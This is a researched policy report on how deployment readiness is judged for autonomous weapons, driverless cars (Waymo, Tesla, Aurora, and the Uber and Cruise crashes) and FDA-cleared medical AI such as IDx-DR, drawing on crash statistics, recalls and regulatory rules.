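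Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised a narrower objection when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defense but said current frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for all lawful purposes, which would have left its own reviewers to judge whether they were reliable enough.

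As of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute may have been about a use that did not exist. Amodei was speaking for a company that knows its product well and stood to lose business by saying this. His statement concerned the models of early 2026, and better ones have appeared since. Neither side published test results showing how often a model picks the wrong target.

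In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the services. A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Because the command would help build uncrewed weapons as well as use them, its commander could become an informed critic of bad weapons, but could also be under pressure to field them quickly, like other senior officers.

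### The Senate's proposal

Putting the senior review into law would prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it and a defense secretary from rewriting it. On June 8, 2026, the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill to do this, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Two days later, the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee approved similar language as part of the annual defense bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text would also create a database of failures and near misses and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee still supported autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of them.

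The Coons-Reed bill is stricter than the directive in some ways. An approval would expire after three years, and weapons exempted under the old process would need a review unless the new law also exempted them. The test office would have to ensure realistic testing of every covered system, however the department bought it, which would close the gap that worried the office's staff.

In other ways the bill is looser. It gives the decision to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. Hegseth told the same official to set up the Barrier Removal Board, so one person would be responsible both for removing obstacles and for deciding whether to approve a weapon. The bill also keeps the exemption for supervised defensive weapons like the Patriot. It adds an exception for a weapon that no human continuously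 monitors, if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on June 5. It would require the Pentagon to update its own directive to address many of the same issues, but leave the details to the department. In the summer of 2026, Liang described the Senate language's chances in the full Congress as uncertain. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting the test office's funding by two-thirds, so the office could have many more weapons to check under the Senate's plan and much less money to check them.

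## How does a company decide that a driverless car can carry the public?

Waymo has published a description of how it decides that new driving software is ready, whereas the Pentagon keeps its weapon reviews secret. Waymo's driverless taxis now operate in 15 American metro areas and have a much better crash record than human drivers. But in November 2026, California barred them from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

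### Twelve criteria and no published targets

Waymo reviews each release against twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three groups:

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Design | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| Driving | Avoiding collisions; predicted collision risk; not blocking traffic; obeying traffic rules; behavior around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations likely to cause severe injuries |
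| Known problems and live service | Worst plausible effect of each software bug; risks that the requirements missed; monitoring of cars in service |

The main objection is that Favarò and colleagues give none of the numerical targets. Readers learn that Waymo compares predicted crash rates with a human benchmark, but not how far below the benchmark a release's predicted rate has to be. They therefore can't check whether a release met its target, or whether the target was strict enough.

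Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks together, after working out which measures to use for the total remaining risk. They also refer readers to separate papers on how Waymo sets some of its targets. The need for agreement is a fair reason not to propose an industry standard yet, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish the numbers it already uses.

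### How three of the criteria work

Collision avoidance testing covers conflicts that somebody else starts, such as a car pulling out of a side street without looking. Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). Reviewers compare whether the software and the model crash and how likely each crash is to injure someone. The software gets a positive mark for a scenario if it does better than the model and a negative mark if it does worse. Each group of similar scenarios has a minimum passing score, so a software release can do worse than the model in some scenarios and still pass.

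A model of a fully attentive driver is harder to beat than the average driver. In 2022, Waymo researchers simulated a set of real fatal crashes and found that the model driver would have avoided 62.5% of them and Waymo's software 75%. The software's lead over the attentive driver was much smaller than its lead over the average driver in crash statistics. The comparison also works only in simulation because, as Waymo explains on its safety data page, nobody knows how many miles people drive while fully attentive, so their actual crash rate can't be calculated.

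Predicted collision risk is an estimate of how often the new release will crash per million miles, at each level of severity. Waymo combines collisions and near-misses from testing and earlier service with simulations of how those events could have gone differently. For instance, a near-miss in which a test driver braked in time might become a crash when simulated without the driver. Reviewers compare the predicted rates with a human benchmark, consider how confident they are in the difference, and check whether the release is worse than earlier ones. Because the estimate is based on past events, it is weakest for situations the cars have rarely encountered.

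The risk management criterion covers dangerous behavior that the written requirements missed. Reviewers rate each such risk by its likelihood and severity. If a risk is still above "very low" after engineers have done what they can to reduce it, it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. Waymo meets the criterion if someone has reviewed and approved every escalated issue and the deadlines are being met. As worded, the criterion could allow a release with known problems still unresolved.

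### From targets to approval

Suppose Waymo plans a release that lets its taxis use freeways. Each evaluation method has an owner who is an expert in it. Before the review, the owners recommend targets, and a steering committee of senior technical and management leaders turns these into guidance for the release. The Safety Board then approves the targets, with any changes it wants.

Once engineers have a candidate release, each owner writes and presents a report on its results. The steering committee considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision. Other reviewers check whether the company can support the new service, including whether it is ready to manage freeway incidents.

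The Safety Board therefore both sets the standard and decides whether the release meets it. Outsiders have to take Waymo's word that the board doesn't lower the targets for a release that falls short.

The approval also covers how Waymo will deploy the release. The board caps the fleet's total miles, divides them among cities, and sets how quickly the software spreads to more cars. It might allow fewer miles in a city with unpredictable downpours, even if the software has the same rain limit everywhere. During the rollout, staff compare the cars' performance with the predictions used to approve the release and can suspend the service.

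Failing any one of the twelve criteria doesn't automatically stop a release. This gives the board room to act on a danger that doesn't show up in any single score. The board could also let a good predicted crash rate outweigh a poor result on, for example, traffic rules, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

### What the auditors checked

Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited the program that produces Waymo's safety case and the remote assistance program, in which human agents give a car extra information when it meets a confusing situation. Over several months, the auditors read policies, interviewed employees, and spent more than a day watching remote assistance. They concluded that the safety case program followed an international standard, ISO 15026-2, and guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium.

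Such an audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its own procedures. But Waymo doesn't report that the auditors judged whether its targets were strict enough or whether any particular release met them, so the audit doesn't resolve the objection about missing numbers.

### The crash record

Results on the road provide a partial check on the targets. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer involving a reported injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer involving an airbag deployment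 (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier Waymo study that found an 80% reduction at 7.1 million miles.

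The figure for serious crashes is less certain because it is based on very few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. If the human figure is exact, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately there. Its mileage is also still slightly short of the 275 million death-free miles that the simplest calculation requires to show a death rate as low as that of human drivers.

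Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of individual Waymo crashes and picked out those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in what gets reported to police may explain some of the gap. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though Benzinga (2026) reports that the sample there was small.

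Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall. It had 90% fewer than people driving new cars with modern driver assistance, so newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

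These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than the average human driver on city streets. They don't establish that every software release was ready, because they combine results from many versions. They also provide little evidence about freeways. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study period, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The newspaper adds that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so a crash puts fewer people at risk of injury.

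### School buses and closed freeways

A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the mistake doesn't show up in crash statistics. The Austin school district recorded 19 such violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began investigating in October 2025. Waymo said it had installed a software fix across the affected fleet by mid-November, and in December it announced a formal recall of more than 3,000 vehicles.

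Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, so on November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has also been investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Obeying traffic rules is one of the twelve criteria, so Waymo's process could have caught the school bus problem. It isn't publicly known whether the reviewers missed it or saw it and judged the risk acceptable.

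The problem on freeways followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own account of events up to the summer:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents, Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix |
| From April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricts freeway driving until the cars respond better to closures |
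| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway service with new software |
| October 1 to November 9 | Eleven more incidents occur in closed freeway lanes |
| November 11 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo from freeways |

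The monitoring worked in that the committee restricted freeway driving within a day of the May incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But Waymo twice decided that its changes were good enough to return to freeways, and both times its cars entered closed lanes again. Its April measures focused on closure signs and planned construction, but in May the cars failed to prioritize a row of cones over other hazards.

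The May incidents also show that one software fault can cause many cars in a fleet to make the same mistake. Seven cars entered closed lanes on the same day because they shared faulty software, whereas a person who misreads a row of cones doesn't cause thousands of other drivers to misread it.

The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended it in every state. Later in November, the company issued two recalls that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signaled by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and as of November 30 Waymo's only remedy was to stay off freeways. The DMV has not set a date for letting the cars back on freeways, and according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of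 Incidents*, it first wants proof that they can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20, 2026. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software could slow down for standing water and then drive into it.

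The crash record still counts, but Waymo's process seems to predict common crashes well and to do much worse with unusual situations that call for a specific response, such as obeying a police officer or staying behind a school bus. Expanding to new roads and cities brings more of these situations, and the record on old roads is weak evidence of how the cars will handle them.

### Aurora and Tesla

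Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, after completing its own safety case. Its trucks had driven about 1,200 miles with nobody on board when it announced the launch, so the company based its decision mainly on three million supervised miles, simulation and other tests.

Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which manufactured the trucks, had asked for this because they contained prototype parts. Aurora said its testing and safety case showed that the person was not necessary for safety. It described the person as an observer and said the software would still do the driving. The request showed that a supplier with its own name on the truck could reach a different view of the same readiness decision and had enough influence to change the conditions of use, but it was not evidence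 that the software was unsafe.

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with a small number of cars, invited riders, and an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026, it began offering some rides without the employee. The rollout was staged and cautious at first, but Tesla had published nothing comparable to Waymo's criteria when it launched the service, so outsiders could not tell what results would justify removing the employee.

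Tesla also disclosed less about its crashes. In its 2025 reports to NHTSA, it withheld the crash descriptions as confidential business information. Teoh and colleagues relied on such descriptions to decide which Waymo crashes were serious enough to count, so nobody could have done the same study of Tesla's cars with the public data. Without Waymo's targets, outsiders can't easily check its decisions in advance, but they can use its crash data to check the results.

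### Who else must approve

California requires two approvals. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a driverless car can operate on public roads, and must be satisfied that it poses no unreasonable risk. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company can carry paying passengers, and reviews its plan for keeping them safe. The plan covers, for example, how riders find the right car and reach a human for help.

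An expansion that the CPUC approved in August 2026 shows how the two agencies' decisions fit together. The DMV had approved new areas and a new vehicle in November 2025. San Diego's transit agency then objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power outage in San Francisco that December. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), CPUC staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility, but the DMV had made its decision a month before the outage. The staff did ask Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions, and approved the plan after receiving its answer.

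California DMV rules adopted in April 2026 require a company to have a safety case and complete at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it applies to deploy driverless cars. Heavy trucks need at least 500,000 miles at each stage. The department can also restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or weather conditions without canceling the company's permit, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026).

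Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. If a car completed 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper bound on its injury crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate on Waymo's data page. The safety case therefore has to supply most of the evidence, and the DMV needs staff who can judge it.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver in California, six have received permits to test without one, and Waymo is the only driverless company to have reached the final stage, a deployment permit. When Tesla opened a ride service in the Bay Area in 2025, it had to use human drivers. Texas required no such permit when Aurora and Tesla launched there, though its legislature passed a law that year requiring state authorization.

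Carmakers certify for themselves that equipment such as brakes and airbags meets federal standards, but no federal standard sets how well a driverless car's software must drive. NHTSA relies on recalls and on the crash reports that companies must file. This approach depends on good data, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says the federal monitoring system needs improvement. The institute wants standard national reporting of crashes and mileage, because researchers can't keep reading every crash description by hand as fleets grow.

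Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires more of the decision to be made before deployment. The government must authorize the vehicle and identify a company responsible for how it drives. A vehicle that travels without anyone in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. Taxi-like services can instead use a separate permit, which requires the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. San Diego's transit agency wanted cities in California to have a similar say. In 2025, the British government said it would allow small pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

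Many other countries use type approval, in which a government authority checks a vehicle design before anyone can sell it. A UN regulation has allowed limited automated driving on motorways under this system since 2021. In January 2026, a UN working party backed a much broader draft that would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring after approval. It sent the draft to the UN's main forum on vehicle regulations for a vote that June. An outside authority would have to examine the safety case before the car went on sale. The United States does not take part in the UN's type-approval system, so an approval issued abroad would not replace self-certification there.

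## What went wrong in the decisions at Uber and Cruise?

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just hit. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

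Uber was testing an unfinished system with an employee at the wheel, while Cruise was carrying the public with nobody in the driver's seat. Uber relied on an attentive operator and Cruise on an automatic pullover, and both safeguards failed.

### What Uber approved

By March 2018, Uber let its cars drive themselves around an 11.2-mile loop in Tempe, day or night, at up to 45 mph, with one employee watching the road. Until the previous autumn, each car had carried two employees, one behind the wheel and one taking notes on a laptop. Uber then simplified note-taking with a tablet and gave the driver both jobs. It told investigators this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). But the second employee was also a safeguard, so Uber needed to decide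 again whether the system was ready without one.

Uber had little evidence to support that decision. Its fleet had driven the loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. That is about a seventh of the mileage that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires for injuries alone. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, Uber's internal audit after the crash recommended that road tests consistently follow successful track and offline tests, which suggests that they had not always done so.

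It is hard to say who approved Uber's self-driving tests. The self-driving unit had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager and so had to judge the risks of a program run by their own department. Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car, so no state official reviewed the decision either.

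### Deadlines, bonuses and Waymo

Most of the evidence about pressure comes from journalists. According to 12News, The New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between operator interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600 miles in California. The companies' different roads, and possibly different rules for intervening, are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 times. Autofile, citing the same investigation, describes mounting pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. Managers also wanted to give Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a glitch-free ride in April.

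Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal emails, reported that in November 2017 a member of Uber's product team set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. The timing suggests a connection, and one employee noted that gentler responses could make the ride smoother. But the engineers said their reason was safety, because sudden maneuvers could endanger other drivers, and they expected the operator to handle real emergencies. Uber similarly told the NTSB that false alarms would have caused unnecessary extreme maneuvers.

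Employees also blamed the bonuses Uber paid for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had since ended them. But it acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers reward miles driven without human intervention, for instance, operators may hesitate to take control.

Five days before the crash, an operations manager named Robbie Miller warned executives that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). The NTSB counted only 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months, but it included only those in self-driving mode, which may explain part of the difference. Another vehicle hit Uber's car in 33 of the 37.

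In its findings and statement of probable cause, the board described how Uber managed risk but did not explain why it managed risk so badly. Neither mentions a launch date, bonuses or Waymo. The board did record that Uber wanted to run more cars with the same staff, which is evidence of pressure to test faster, but not of rivalry with a particular company.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never identified her as a pedestrian:

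| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between those two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
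| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using its record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, though the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and they encountered them routinely.

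Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake. If braking within that limit could no longer prevent a crash, the car was supposed to sound an alarm and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

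When the delay began, the car was about 73 feet from her, judging by its recorded speeds. Police found in tests that it could brake hard enough to stop from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even without the delay the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Before resuming testing, Uber solved the radar problem by changing its radars' frequency, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking commands had priority. These conflicts were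 therefore a reason to delay testing until engineers had fixed them.

### How much blame belongs to the operator?

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Green, a critic of the report, objects that terms such as "probable cause" obscure the real explanation and imply blame.

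Uber could have predicted Vasquez's lapse, which matters more for a readiness decision than the lapse itself. Research in many industries shows that people are bad at watching for rare failures in automation, and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked the videos from its in-car cameras. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

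Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators, stayed on a one-mile loop and drove no faster than 25 mph. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber had removed the one-second delay. A camera system alerted operators who looked away, and Uber had set up a safety department independent of the development team. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. The NTSB saw these reforms as a real change in the company's approach to safety. Uber sold the unit to Aurora, the self-driving truck developer, in December 2020.

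### What Cruise approved

Cruise faced much more outside scrutiny because it needed permits from both California agencies. In August 2023, the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City fire and transport officials had objected that stalled robotaxis were getting in the way of emergency vehicles and buses. About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

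Cruise's main public evidence was its crash rate. It reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Even if those figures were right, a million miles is too few to learn much about severe crashes. It provides even less evidence about how a car behaves after hitting someone, because that hardly ever happens.

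The company also had ambitious targets. General Motors had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and Cruise was preparing to enter several new cities. Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging, and that Cruise put a higher priority on removing drivers. The targets gave Cruise a motive to expand quickly, but they aren't evidence that anyone knew about the problem with the pullover and accepted it to stay on schedule.

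### The mistaken pullover

The woman was crossing against a red light when a hit-and-run driver knocked her into the Cruise car's path, according to Local News Matters (2024). The car ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was still underneath.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the second movement happened because the software misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car. The software was programmed to respond to such a collision by moving the car out of traffic. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which analyzes the reports that Cruise commissioned, explains that the pullover was a safety feature. It was meant to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a reasonably safe state for a car that can't continue its trip. Pulling over usually reduces risk, but here it caused a second injury.

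In Cruise's defense, a human driver started the accident, and E&E News' *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* says that the Cruise car did not cause it. Koopman responds that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting the woman. Its software did not recognize that a car in the next lane was about to hit her, and lost track of her after it did. In any case, the other driver had no part in the decision to pull over.

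### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging damaged the company at least as much as the serious software fault did. Its contracted remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, and its crisis team worked it out early the next morning. In meetings that day, Cruise employees tried to show officials a video of the whole incident, though poor internet connections interrupted some of the showings. The employees did not tell the officials about the dragging, and the company's written report to NHTSA also left it out.

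Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. Ten months later, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise resolved a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The firm's more favorable conclusion deserves less weight because Cruise was its client and later accepted responsibility for the false report.

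Cruise's penalties were small. Fortune (2024) reported that the company offered California's utilities commission $75,000 when facing a possible fine of $1.5 million. It eventually paid $112,500. NHTSA fined Cruise another $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The federal criminal case added $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the charge under a three-year agreement.

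On October 24, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, lost most of its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

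### Checks that would have stopped the cars

By Cruise's own figures, its cars passed the crash-rate comparison, so that test would not have stopped their deployment. Cruise needed a separate criterion for what a car does after hitting a person. Koopman suggests that the car should stay still until a remote worker confirms it can move safely. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to install software that keeps them stationary after a similar crash. If a reviewer had asked beforehand how the car would know that nobody was underneath it, Cruise would have had to make that change before carrying passengers.

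Uber needed only to require that a car running its software avoid pedestrians at least as well as the same car without it. Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, later recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. An ordinary 2017 Volvo XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber's version would very probably have failed that test. Uber already used motorized dummies on its own track to teach operators to watch for pedestrians.

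## What must a medical AI product show before it is sold?

A company that wants to sell medical AI in the United States usually has to compare its product only with one already on sale. It rarely has to show that patients do better when their doctors use the software. Uber could have compared its test car with an ordinary Volvo, but nobody required it to.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device, and most of these products need the agency's permission before they can be sold.

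### Three routes to market

The route depends on how much harm the device could do and whether a similar one already exists. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, traced the routes of 691 AI devices that had reached the market by July 2023:

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
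| 510(k), named after a section of the law | Those similar to a device already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to that device | 668 |
| De Novo | New types with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, with no earlier device to compare | 20 |
| Premarket approval | Those that could cause serious injury or illness | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, under the strictest review | 3 |

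The 510(k) route requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an older one, called its predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, but it can use different technology if the differences don't raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The maker usually supplies test results, which can come from running the software on stored scans. The route doesn't require a trial in which doctors use the product on new patients.

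FDA publishes a summary of each decision, but the summaries for AI devices often give little detail. Lin and colleagues found that 323 of the 691 summaries did not state the study design. Six reported a randomized trial and three reported patient outcomes. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. FDA's reviewers may have seen more evidence than the summaries contain, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the product usually hasn't.

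### How equivalence passes down a chain

In an invented example, three companies make products that help radiologists measure lung nodules. The first makes a digital ruler, which FDA clears without a clinical trial because it only measures distances on a screen. FDA then clears the second company's program, which outlines a nodule when the radiologist clicks on it, after the company shows that the program's measurements agree with the ruler's. The third company replaces the outlining program with a neural network and compares the two on 300 stored scans. Each comparison may be sound, but nobody has tested whether patients benefit from the measurements, or how the neural network performs in a hospital with different scanners.

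According to Lin and colleagues, about a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) belong to a chain of comparisons with earlier devices that starts with one that did not use AI.

Small losses can add up along the chain. Suppose reviewers accept new products with detection rates up to two percentage points below their predicates', because the difference is clinically minor. If the first product finds 90% of cases and each of five successors loses the full two points, the last one finds 80% and misses twice as many cases as the first. This is a worst case, and many new products are better than their predicates. But comparing each product only with the previous one can't detect the cumulative decline.

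In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the evidence, arguing that if a predicate device had no rigorous clinical validation, its successors can lack it too.

### IDx-DR and its successors

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. FDA had never authorized an AI system to make a diagnosis by itself, so IDx-DR had no predicate. In 2018 it went through the De Novo route with a prospective trial, in which researchers enrolled patients and then tested the system on them.

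The trial, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. Clinic staff operated the system after standardized training. Specialist photographers took more detailed images of the same patients, and an independent reading center graded those images to determine who had the disease.

The researchers set two main thresholds in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5%. The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, about 238 would have the disease. The system would detect 208 of them, miss 30, and send about 71 people without the disease to an eye specialist.

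The true sensitivity could be below the 85% threshold, because only 198 participants had the disease and the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. For the whole interval to lie above 85% with the same measured sensitivity, the trial would have needed roughly 890 people with the disease. Even so, this is much better evidence than most AI devices have, because the patients and clinics resembled those the company wanted to sell the product for, and nobody could adjust the thresholds afterwards.

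The trial also found that the system could get a usable image 96.1% of the time. A patient with an unreadable image gets no diagnosis. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, published in January 2026, found that both sensitivity and specificity fell when the calculation included patients with missing or unreadable images.

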